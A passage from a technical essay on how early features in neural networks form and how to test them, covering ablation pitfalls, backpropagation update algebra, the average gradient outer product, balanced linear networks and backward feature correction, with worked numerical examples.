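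### Two neurons with the same signal

Redundancy can produce this pattern, as a small example shows. Suppose two early neurons, A and B, each output 1 if an image contains a vertical edge and 0 if it doesn't. Two neurons in the next layer compute

P = max(0, A + B)
Q = max(0, A + B − 1)

and the network's output is P − Q. It reports an edge when the output is above 0.5. Half of the test images contain an edge.

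| Neurons left | Output with an edge | Output without an edge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 100% |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Removing just one of the two neurons that detect vertical edges doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. Removing both reduces accuracy to chance, because the network then gives the same answer for every image. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use vertical edges, even though they are the only feature it uses.

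One remedy is to test combinations. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes Neuron Shapley, which estimates each neuron's importance while allowing for its interactions with others. In the example, A and B can be removed in either order. Removing the first neuron has no effect, and removing the second causes a drop of 50 percentage points, so each gets an average of 25. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternative sets of neurons that could support the same answer were common when the model's confidence was low, and less common when it was high.

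Another remedy is to remove the feature from all the neurons that carry it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) does this in the first layer of a language model whose neurons perform explicit logical operations. Ablating the output of one neuron that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The researchers then found the direction in the layer's activity that separates the two kinds of word and removed it from the layer's whole output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The damage was concentrated where one would expect, for instance at function words when the function-word direction was removed.

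This is the clearest recent evidence that a network can depend on an early feature without depending on any one neuron that carries it. The ratios don't give the absolute size of the effect, though, and the model's unusual design makes it uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary networks. Gorton also found curve features spread across several neurons in InceptionV1, so silencing the ten known curve neurons might leave some of the information about curves in place.

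### Later layers that compensate

In the example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present, but in some networks a later layer changes its output when an earlier part is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer than before.

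After an ablation, some late layers that normally reduce the score of the model's leading answer also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training and so encourages backups, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

An ablation therefore measures a network that has already compensated for part of the damage, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out. It is less clear how much this matters for early features. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation against a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the output score when everything else stays the same. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them still had a large total effect because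 their influence passed through later layers.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the apparent repair after a layer is removed may occur because the next layer was already cancelling part of that layer's contribution. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the layer just before it had added to the model's internal activity, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction, which would make the net loss smaller than the layer's original contribution. The pattern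 was absent early in training and developed later, so the models learned it.

### Activity that never occurred in training

Redundancy and compensation make a feature look less important than it is. Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's importance, because it can give later layers combinations of activity that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may then come from these unfamiliar combinations rather than from the missing information.

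Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their mean activation did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. This is probably because many neurons, like curve detector 379, are usually silent. Later layers receive a zero from such a neuron most of the time, but a weak signal at every position in every image is unusual. In the worked example, setting A to its mean of 0.5 raises the output for images without an edge from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for reporting an edge, even though B still carries all the information. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

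In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network, the upper layers worked when reset to their initial weights but failed when given fresh random ones. Both sets of weights came from the same distribution, and neither contained anything learned from the images. The fresh weights failed because the other layers had adapted to a network that started from the original set. When a first layer fails after a reset, part of the reason may similarly be that the layers above no longer receive the patterns they were trained on.

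The damage may be much smaller if the other layers can adapt during training. Zhang and colleagues reset all the blocks except the first in each stage of a 152-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the network performed badly. They then trained a new network with the same blocks frozen at their random initial weights from the start. Its error rate was 9.17%, compared with 8.54% for the fully trained network. A network trained without those blocks had an error rate of 9.23%. A part can therefore be essential to a finished network even when training could have produced a good network without it. These blocks were not the first layers, so the experiment did not directly test edge filters.

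### Which claim ablation can support

Ablation can support present use, one of the three readings of the explanation from later use. The evidence is strong when removing a feature causes a large, specific drop in performance and several kinds of replacement give similar results. A small drop is weaker evidence against present use, because another neuron may carry the same signal or a later layer may compensate.

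Ablation can't establish that the error signal from later layers produced an early feature, as the earlier example of fixed Gabor filters showed. Resetting a layer comes closer to establishing this, since it shows that training changed the layer in ways the others now rely on. But all the layers changed together, so the reset would do the same damage if the edge filters had formed for another reason and the later layers had adapted to them.

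Ablation can't show that an early feature needed the later layers in order to form, because removing the feature only tests what the later layers can do without it. Removing the later layers from a trained network wouldn't show this either, because early features such as edge filters would already have formed.

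## How the error signal from later layers changes early weights

The equations of backpropagation give the exact change that each training step makes to an early filter's weights, which explains part of how the filter forms. For any one input, the later layers contribute only a single number to an early neuron's update. This number determines how far the neuron's weights move towards or away from the input pattern.

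### The update for one neuron

Consider one early neuron in a network whose output is a single number. Its input *x* and its weights *w* are lists of numbers of equal length. It computes the weighted sum *h* = *w* · *x* and passes on the activation *z* = σ(*h*), where σ is a fixed function such as rectification. The layers above combine this activation with those of other neurons to produce the output *ŷ*. If the target is *y*, the squared loss is

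L = ½(y − ŷ)²

A change in *w* changes *h*, which changes *ŷ*, which changes *L*. The chain rule multiplies the rates of change along this path, and a step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

Δw = η · (y − ŷ) · g · x

where η is the step size, *y* − *ŷ* is the output error, and *g* = ∂*ŷ*/∂*h* is the neuron's sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the neuron's weighted sum rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the sensitivity from the layer above:

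g = σ′(h) · Σₖ vₖ gₖ

In this formula, σ′(*h*) is the slope of σ at *h*, *vₖ* is the weight from this neuron to neuron *k* in the next layer, and *gₖ* is neuron *k*'s sensitivity. The error signal at this neuron's activation is −(*y* − *ŷ*) · Σₖ *vₖgₖ*. With many outputs or a classification loss, the product (*y* − *ŷ*) · *g* becomes a sum over outputs, but still one number for each input.

Suppose the network is one rectified neuron followed by a read-out weight *a*, so that *ŷ* = *a* · *z*. The input is (1, 2), the early weights are (0.5, 0.25) and the target is 5. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the activation and the slope are both 1, and the sensitivity is *a*. The last column uses a step size of 0.01.

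| Read-out *a* | Output | Error | Sensitivity | Error × sensitivity × input | New early weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | (6, 12) | (0.56, 0.37) |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | (−6, −12) | (0.44, 0.13) |

With a read-out weight of 2, the neuron's response to this input rises from 1 to 1.3, and with a read-out weight of −1, it falls to 0.7. Both changes bring the output closer to 5. With a read-out weight of 0, the early weights don't change, even though the error is 5. The read-out weight itself changes by 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05, so the early weights start to change at the next step.

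The read-out weight sets the size and sign of the update, but both non-zero updates lie along (1, 2). No read-out weight could produce an update along (2, 1) or one that changes only the first early weight.

### A weighted sum of inputs

Adding up the updates over all of training gives

final w = initial w + Σ c · x

where the sum runs over every input at every step and each coefficient *c* is η · (*y* − *ŷ*) · *g* for that input at that step. For a convolutional filter, the inputs are the image patches it covers. Weight decay shrinks the initial weights and the older terms without adding any new pattern. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, break the formula, though the gradients they start from still have this form.

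The formula limits what a filter can learn. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight never receives an update. But this limit matters little for natural photographs, because training covers many millions of patches, which can combine into almost any pattern.

The coefficients therefore affect which feature the weights detect. Suppose there are two patches of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With coefficients of 1 and −1, they add up to (1, −1), which detects an edge. With coefficients of 1 and 1, they add up to (1, 1), which detects brightness. The patches come from the data, and the objective and the later layers determine the coefficients.

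But a filter can gain some structure even if the coefficients carry no useful information. If they were random numbers unrelated to the patches, the sum would still tend to follow the components along which the patches vary most. Chowers and Weiss derived a similar preference early in training, in a network with no later layers to train. Later layers can influence the filter through the coefficients, but we can't tell from the weighted sum alone how much the content of their signal matters.

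### Learning below untrained layers

At the start of training, the later layers are random. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) worked out what a layer learns when the weights above it are random and very small.

Three things then become simpler. The network's output is close to zero, so the error is close to the target *y*. The signal from above hardly varies between inputs, so a fixed random number *a* for each neuron can stand in for it. And because *h* is small, the slope σ′(*h*) is roughly σ′(0) + σ″(0) · *h*, where σ″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Substituting these into the update and averaging over the training set gives, for the first layer,

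Δw ≈ η · a · [σ′(0) · u + σ″(0) · C w]

u = average of y · x  
C = average of y · x xᵀ

These averages are the label-weighted moments of the input. The matrix *x xᵀ* lists the product of every pair of pixel values. Suppose the network sorts equal numbers of animals and vehicles, with *y* = 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Then *u* is half the difference between the average animal image and the average vehicle image, and *C* is half the difference between the two classes in how pairs of pixels vary together. Repeatedly adding a multiple of *C w* to *w* amplifies the patterns whose squared response differs most between the classes.

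The later layers contribute only *a*, which varies randomly from neuron to neuron. It affects how fast a neuron learns and in which direction, but it carries no information about what a good classifier will eventually need. The labels also affect learning because they appear in both averages. A training objective can therefore shape the first layer through later layers that have learned nothing. The explanation from later use tends not to distinguish this influence of the objective from the influence of what later layers have learned.

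The proof needs strong assumptions. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes rectification. The layers train one at a time, and the initial weights are much smaller in each successive layer. The result covers only the short period when the layer's weights stay near their initial size. If that size is α, then *u* changes the weights by an amount of order α, *C* by order α², and the omitted terms by order α³.

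To test whether the result holds for real images, Dandi and colleagues turned it into a training procedure called Neural LoFi. It computes *u* and *C*, keeps their leading patterns, mixes these at random, applies a nonlinear function, and repeats the process on the output to build the next layer. On CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, the first convolutional layer learned a colour-sensitive pattern, followed by local contrasts and edge-like filters, without any error signal from later layers. Neural LoFi matched or beat ordinary gradient descent when there were few training images or few training steps, but gradient descent did better with more of both.

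Dandi and colleagues also trained four-layer networks one layer at a time. As each layer trained, its leading directions moved towards the ones Neural LoFi had found. Training all the layers together did not produce such a clean sequence.

The labels may contribute less to the edge-like filters than the procedure suggests. *C* is a difference between two tables of patch statistics. If images have similar statistics at every position, the leading patterns in each table are wave-like whatever the labels are, and those in the difference will tend to be too. The labels would then mainly determine which patterns come first. Running the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much the real labels add.

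The label-weighted average *u* also appears in a different calculation. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) took one gradient step in a very wide linear network. Every layer gained one new direction, set by the correlation between inputs and targets. The strength of the change at layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 for the first layer and 14 for the third, so the first layer changes least. In 2022, Ba and colleagues had found a similar new direction in the first layer of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer.

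Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that when inputs vary equally in all directions, a predictor using the new features can't beat a well-tuned one using the original features. The new features can give a better predictor when the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target.

The approximation no longer holds once the later layers have learned something. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026), the fixed number *a* becomes a quantity that varies with the input. The coefficients in the weighted sum then begin to reflect what the later layers detect, so joint training can revise early features accordingly, a process called backward feature correction.

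### The average gradient outer product

Another theory describes the first layer after training, using only the network's output and how it responds to small changes in the input. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed it for networks in which every neuron sees the whole input, and a version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. If *W*₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row for each neuron, they propose that after training

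W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the sum runs over the *n* training inputs. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal gives each pixel's average squared influence on the output, while the diagonal of *W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ gives the total squared weight that the first layer places on each pixel. The other entries do the same for pairs of pixels. The proposal is therefore that the first layer puts the most weight on whatever most affects the output.

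In networks that classified faces, the correlation between the two matrices was 0.993 for stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted these initial weights before comparing, so that random starting values wouldn't affect the comparison.

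The matrices can also show what a network relies on. A network trained to detect lipstick reached an accuracy of 90.79%, but both matrices gave the most weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. The first layer had mostly learned features other than lipstick that separated the labels in those photographs.

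*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compares two matrices for each convolutional layer. The first is the covariance of the layer's filters. The second is the average outer product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to patches of the layer's input, summed over positions. In AlexNet and VGG13 models pretrained on ImageNet, the correlation between the two matrices exceeded 0.9 in every convolutional layer. In early layers, both matrices responded most strongly to the patches of a photograph that contained edges.

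Beaglehole and colleagues then produced edge detectors with a kernel machine instead of a neural network. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new image with the training images under a chosen measure of similarity. They fitted it to photographs of house numbers, computed the average gradient outer product over patches, used that matrix to adjust the measure of similarity, and repeated the process. The resulting matrices responded to edges, including those in ImageNet photographs. Sensitivity to edges can therefore arise without any later layers, though the method still needs labels and a predictor fitted to them.

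Part of the agreement follows from the chain rule, whatever the first layer has learned. Let *s*(*x*) be the list of the first-layer neurons' sensitivities for input *x*. Then ∇*f*(*x*) = *W*₁ᵀ*s*(*x*), and the average gradient outer product equals

W₁ᵀ S W₁, where S = average of s(x) s(x)ᵀ

The first layer's weights appear on both sides of the proposed relation. If the neurons' sensitivities are equally strong on average and uncorrelated with one another, *S* is a multiple of the identity matrix and the relation holds for every possible *W*₁. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proof for deep rectified networks works this way. It assumes random, infinitely wide later layers and an arbitrary fixed first layer, so it would apply equally to hand-designed Gabor filters. Training does seem to strengthen the relation, because Beaglehole and colleagues found lower correlations before training than after.

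| Setting | Status of the relation |
|---|---|
| One training example, first layer starting at zero, later layers fixed | Proved for any number of steps |
| Many examples, first layer starting at zero, one step | Proved, including for some convolutional networks |
| Deep rectified network with random, infinitely wide later layers | Proved for any first layer |
| Deep linear network with balanced starting weights (explained below) | Proved throughout training, with a changed exponent |
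| Ordinary nonlinear networks after full training | Observed, with known exceptions |

The first result in the table follows from the weighted sum. With only one training example, every update to the early weights lies along the same input, so both matrices can contain only that pattern. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) explains the early growth of the agreement through simple statistics of the inputs and labels, and proves part of this account in particular high-dimensional settings.

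*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives an exception small enough to check by hand. The function max(0, *x*₁) + max(0, *x*₂) needs two rectified neurons, one for each input, so *W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ is the identity matrix. If the four combinations of positive and negative inputs are equally common, the average gradient outer product has 1/2 in its diagonal entries and 1/4 in the others. No nonzero power of that matrix is proportional to the identity. Yet the Pearson correlation between the two matrices' entries, the measure Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change it. Such an extreme case is unlikely in matrices with thousands of rows, but it shows that a high correlation doesn't establish proportionality.

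*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes a stronger exception, in which the two matrices are almost uncorrelated when nearly all inputs in an artificial dataset are identical.

The relation doesn't explain why individual filters prefer one angle, because mixing the filters with a rotation matrix leaves *W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ unchanged. The energy profiles of Chowers and Weiss don't explain this preference either.

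### Different early features, same function

Even complete knowledge of what a network computes may not determine what its early layer detects. In a linear network with two layers, the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and for any invertible matrix *M*,

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

Applying an invertible transformation *M* to the early features and *M*⁻¹ in the later layer leaves every output unchanged, along with any loss that depends only on the output.

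Suppose a network must compute the left pixel minus the right pixel in a two-pixel image. One early neuron could copy the left pixel and another the right, with read-out weights of 1 and −1. Choosing an *M* with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) makes one early neuron detect an edge and the other detect overall brightness, with read-out weights of 1 and 0. Both networks compute the same function, but only the second has an edge detector in its early layer.

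Rectification removes much of this freedom in narrow networks. The function in Tansley and colleagues' exception bends where *x*₁ or *x*₂ crosses zero, and each bend requires a neuron that switches on at that point. A network with only two hidden neurons therefore needs one for each bend, and only their scale can vary. Adding more neurons and another layer restores the freedom, because two rectified neurons with opposite weights can pass on a plain weighted sum, since max(0, *h*) − max(0, −*h*) = *h*, and the next layer can combine such sums into the features the function requires.

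### What balanced weights add

Gradient descent doesn't choose freely among the networks that compute the same function. Two adjacent linear layers are balanced if

W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ

Tansley and colleagues build on a 2018 result by Arora and colleagues, who showed that the difference between the two sides never changes if the training steps are infinitely small. If all the weights start close to zero, both sides do too, so the layers stay almost balanced throughout training.

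On the diagonal, balance means that the squares of each early neuron's incoming weights have the same sum as the squares of its outgoing weights. The brightness detector in the two-pixel example violates this, because its incoming sum is 2 and its outgoing sum is 0. The network that copies the two pixels meets this condition but fails off the diagonal, where balance requires neurons with related outgoing weights to have related incoming weights too. In a balanced network that computes left minus right, every active early neuron has incoming weights proportional to (1, −1). Training from small initial weights would therefore produce edge detectors here, even though a network could compute the same function without them.

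The equations that Saxe and colleagues derived for linear networks in 2014, which Dandi and colleagues restate, show how the two layers grow together. Let α be how strongly the early layer picks up a pattern, β how strongly the later layer reads it, and *s* the pattern's correlation with the target. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and starting weights,

rate of change of α = β(s − αβ)  
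rate of change of β = α(s − αβ)

Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other's strength, until αβ reaches *s*. Multiplying the first equation by α and the second by β makes their right-hand sides equal, so α² and β² always grow at the same rate.

A version of this holds for a single rectified neuron, as the earlier worked example shows. With a read-out weight of 2, the early weights change in proportion to (6, 12) and the read-out weight changes in proportion to 3. Multiplying each early weight by its change and adding the results gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 6, and the read-out weight times its change is also 2 × 3 = 6. The sum of the squared early weights therefore grows at the same rate as the squared read-out weight when the steps are very small.

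This partly supports the explanation from later use. If an early neuron starts with tiny weights, its incoming weights can grow large only if its outgoing weights do too, so a feature can't become strong unless later layers use it. But the two sets of weights grow together, and the equality doesn't determine which pattern the neuron learns to detect.

Real training uses larger steps and larger initial weights, so the weights start out less balanced than this. In linear networks, weight decay shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt), where λ is the decay strength and *t* is the training time. Balance also makes the average gradient outer product relation exact in a linear network with *L* layers, if we take the *L*th root of its right-hand side. When Tansley and colleagues trained a network with five linear layers from unbalanced weights, the cosine similarity between the two sides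 of this corrected relation rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

Balance does not fully determine what each neuron in a linear network detects. If *Q* is a rotation, the weights *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*ᵀ are also balanced and compute the same function. In a network with several outputs, a rotation could turn a vertical-edge detector and a horizontal-edge detector into two neurons that each respond to a mixture of both, without changing the loss or the balance. Trained filters must therefore respond mainly to a single angle because of something these linear equations leave out, such as rectification or pooling.

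## Why joint training can find early features that layer-by-layer training misses

Later layers affect an early neuron's update through the output error and the neuron's sensitivity. While those layers are untrained, the error is close to the target and the sensitivity is roughly a random constant. Both change as the later layers learn, and each change can improve early features in a way that training one layer at a time cannot.

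### A lower layer that fits too much

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, showed how a change in the error can improve an early feature. One of their examples is a network that has to compute

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

from the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its neurons square their weighted sums instead of rectifying them, and its lowest trainable layer receives the squares of the inputs. A neuron in that layer can therefore compute x₁⁴, but nothing above the fourth degree. The next layer squares again and can reach the eighth degree. Ideally, the lower layer would compute x₁⁴ and 2x₂⁴, and the upper layer would build the complex term from them.

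When the lower layer trains alone, it learns the best fourth-degree approximation to the whole target, including the part that the upper layer should handle. If A stands for x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, the complex term is

0.1(A + x₃²)² = 0.1A² + 0.2A·x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴

The lower layer can fit 0.1x₃⁴ exactly. It can't compute A·x₃², which has degree six, but it can approximate part of it, because x₁⁴x₃² tends to be large when x₁²x₃² is large. Allen-Zhu and Li give this as a possible result:

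(x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

The first bracket expands to x₁⁴ + 0.63x₁²x₃² + 0.1x₃⁴. A neuron that should respond only to x₁ now also responds to x₃. Allen-Zhu and Li call this over-fitting, but more training examples would not fix it, because the layer is too simple to match the target and uses x₃ to make up some of the difference.

If training now freezes this layer and moves on to the next, the unwanted x₃ stays in the features that the upper layer must use. If both layers train together, the upper layer learns to approximate the complex term, which removes most of that term from the output error. The x₃ terms in the lower layer then no longer help reduce the error. They make the output too high whenever x₁²x₃² is large, so the error signal reduces the neuron's weight on x₃².

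The upper layer can do this even though it starts from flawed features, as a second example shows. The target is

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

where α is small. Trained alone, the lower layer may learn (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)², which is wrong by an amount of order α. The upper layer inherits this mistake, but its whole contribution to the output is multiplied by α, so the resulting output error is only of order α². This leaves the lower layer with a much cleaner target, and its own mistake can shrink to order α². Better lower features then improve the upper layer, and so on. With α = 0.1, successive rounds leave errors of roughly 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. In real training the rounds overlap, because all the layers change at once.

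### The error bound and its assumptions

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this result. Suppose the first *m* layers have trained, and *k* is one of them. Then, leaving out some factors,

average of ‖S*ₖ(x) − U Sₖ(x)‖² ≲ (α²ₘ₊₁ + ε²) / α²ₖ

Here *S*\*ₖ(*x*) is the list of features that the target function uses at layer *k*, and *S*ₖ(*x*) is the list the network has learned. *U* is a rotation, αₖ is the size of layer *k*'s contribution to the target, and ε is the output error of the *m* trained layers. So the squared error in an early feature is at most about the sum of the next untrained layer's squared contribution and the squared output error, divided by the squared contribution of the feature's own layer.

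Suppose three layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01. When only the lowest layer has trained, the α² term in the bound for its features is 0.1² = 0.01. Training the second layer reduces this term to 0.0001, and training the third removes it, because there are no more layers to add. Then only the remaining output error limits the accuracy of the early features.

The bound holds only up to a rotation, so the learned neurons may be mixtures of the target's features, as in the balanced linear networks described earlier.

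The theorem also needs several strong assumptions:

- The target is itself a network with quadratic activations and the same pattern of connections as the learner, so there are true early features to recover.
- Each deeper layer contributes much less to the target than the one below it.
- The layers get narrower with depth, some connections skip layers, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or certain mixtures of Gaussians.
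- The depth grows more slowly than log log *d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log *d* is about 2.6.

The training procedure is a modified version of gradient descent. It adds layers in stages as the loss falls, uses a matrix decomposition to initialize part of each new layer, and includes extra penalties and a little random noise. Allen-Zhu and Li say that these changes simplify the proof and that gradient steps do essentially all the learning.

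Under these conditions, the network can reach any chosen accuracy, and the number of examples and steps it needs grows only polynomially as the inputs increase and the permitted error shrinks. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that kernel machines and several other methods need vastly more. They argue, using examples like the ones above, that layer-wise training is unlikely to succeed, but they don't prove that it fails.

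The assumption that matters most for real images is that each successive layer contributes less. As evidence, Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point of accuracy. This is suggestive, but the accuracy of separate networks doesn't measure how much each layer contributes inside one deep network. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite their own earlier experiments, in which deep networks failed to learn this kind of layered target when the contributions did not shrink.

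When the contributions do shrink, the theory predicts only small corrections to the lower layers because those layers already fit most of the target. The image experiments in the same paper are consistent with this: a layer's weights before and after correction had a correlation above 0.9.

### Taking over part of the fit

This differs from the explanation based on later use. In Allen-Zhu and Li's first example, the early feature improves because a later layer takes over a part of the target that the early layer was fitting badly, not because the later layer needs the feature as an input. Subtracting 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)² from the training labels by hand would have the same effect without a later layer. The early layer's target would then be x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and responding to x₃ would only increase its error.

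The path of the correction supports this reading. In the network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, every layer also contributes directly to the output, so the error signal can reach an early layer either directly or through the weights of the layers above. They conclude from their theorem that most of the correction takes the direct path. They also cite other researchers' experiments on ResNets, in which accuracy was comparable when the error signal was stopped from passing through the blocks' weights and travelled only through the shortcuts around them. The direct signal depends on the remaining error in the output and carries no separate information about which inputs the later layers could use.

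Sometimes a later layer does need particular early features, and taking over part of the fit doesn't provide them. In the example with α, the lower layer could use the identity

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²

Two neurons that compute the squares on the right perform the lower layer's own task perfectly, but no quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and the two neurons' outputs can produce the upper term. Allen-Zhu and Li solve this in their proof by making the lower layer wider. Random starting weights lead its neurons to learn many different mixtures of x₁² and x₂², and with three or more of these mixtures, the next layer can almost always separate x₁⁴ from x₂⁴.

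These results support the production claim, because the content of the error signal changes the early feature. They only partly support the dependence claim, because a rough version of the feature forms without the later layer, though joint training makes it accurate.

### Pairing an early feature with a later response

The sensitivity also changes during training, and this can affect which features an early layer finds. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (October 2026), Dandi and colleagues extend their layer-wise theory to include this effect by replacing each early neuron's random constant with a sensitivity that depends on the input.

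The extension uses a cross-layer correlation matrix,

A = average of y · g(x) z(x)ᵀ

where *y* is the label and *z*(*x*) is the input to the early layer, which for the first layer is the image itself. The list *g*(*x*) gives the output's sensitivity to each neuron in the layer above the early one. Each entry of *A* measures how one input value and one later neuron's sensitivity vary together, weighted by the label.

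Take one early neuron with incoming weights *w* and outgoing weights *v*. When both are small,

rate of change of w = c · Aᵀv  
rate of change of v = c · A w

where *c* is a constant. The matrix can be broken down into pairs (its singular vectors), each of which joins a pattern in the early layer's input to a response in the layer above, with a strength *s*. Let *p* be how strongly the neuron detects the early pattern, and *q* how strongly its outgoing weights match the later response. For each pair, the equations become

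rate of change of p = c · s · q  
rate of change of q = c · s · p

The sum *p* + *q* grows exponentially and the difference *p* − *q* shrinks. If *p* starts at 0.01 and *q* at 0, then by the time *c* · *s* · *t* reaches 3, *p* is 0.1007 and *q* is 0.1002. The neuron has learned to detect a feature and pass it on at the same rate. The equations for linear networks in the previous section behave the same way at the start of training.

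For patterns and responses of a fixed size, the strongest pair is the one whose product correlates best with the label. Neither has to predict the label alone. Suppose a cue in the image and a response in a later layer are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is their product. Each then gives no information about the label on its own.

| Early cue | Later response | Label | Label × cue | Label × cue × response |
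|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | **1** |

A method that correlates the cue alone with the label finds no correlation, but a method that first multiplies the cue by the later response finds a perfect one. Dandi and colleagues suggest fur texture as a possible cue in real images. It might be more informative about the label when combined with a later response to eyes or ears than it is alone.

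The proof of paired growth covers only the case where one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights train while every other weight stays fixed. It makes the same assumptions about activation functions and initial weights as the layer-wise theory, and neither shows what a network has learned by the end of training.

### A direction that layer-wise learning cannot detect

Dandi and colleagues also construct a task in which layer-wise learning misses some early features. The target function computes three groups of features, U, V and W, from random inputs. It uses U to compute two numbers, Q and Z, and uses V and W together to compute a sign S, which is +1 or −1. The label is a shifted and squashed version of

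Q + Z·S

Positive and negative values of Z are equally common, and changing the sign of Z reverses the effect of S on the label. Multiplying the label by any product of a V feature and a W feature and averaging over all inputs therefore gives zero. Forward Neural LoFi, the layer-wise procedure, relies on such averages, so it can't find V and W however many examples it has. Replacing the label with a function of the label doesn't help.

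With a signal from above, the procedure can find them:

1. Layer-wise learning finds U, and then Q and Z in the next layer.
2. A predictor fitted to Q and Z has no access to S. But the squashing makes the average label depend on Z² as well as Q, so the predictor's sensitivity to Z is roughly proportional to Z.
3. Multiplying the label by this sensitivity turns the Z·S part into Z²·S. Since Z² is never negative, the average no longer cancels.
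4. The early layer repeats its search with the modified label and finds V and W.

For the simulated version, the theory predicts that finding U takes about *d*^2.5 examples and finding V and W takes about *d*³, where *d* is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that is 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples, ignoring constants. In simulations with ordinary gradient descent, joint training also recovered hidden directions that layer-wise training missed.

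This is the clearest case so far of an early feature that depends on later layers. But the later layer's useful response comes from learning Z, before the network has found V or W. The response changes the weight of each example, which reveals a correlation already in the data, but it doesn't specify the missing features.

The *d*³ figure relies on an approximation whose error Dandi and colleagues have not fully bounded, and they don't give complete proofs for finite numbers of examples. They also designed the task so that the correlations would cancel exactly, which may rarely happen in natural images. Edge-like filters, at least, don't seem to need a signal from later layers, since the forward procedure found them in CIFAR-10 images without one.

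### Results on CIFAR-10

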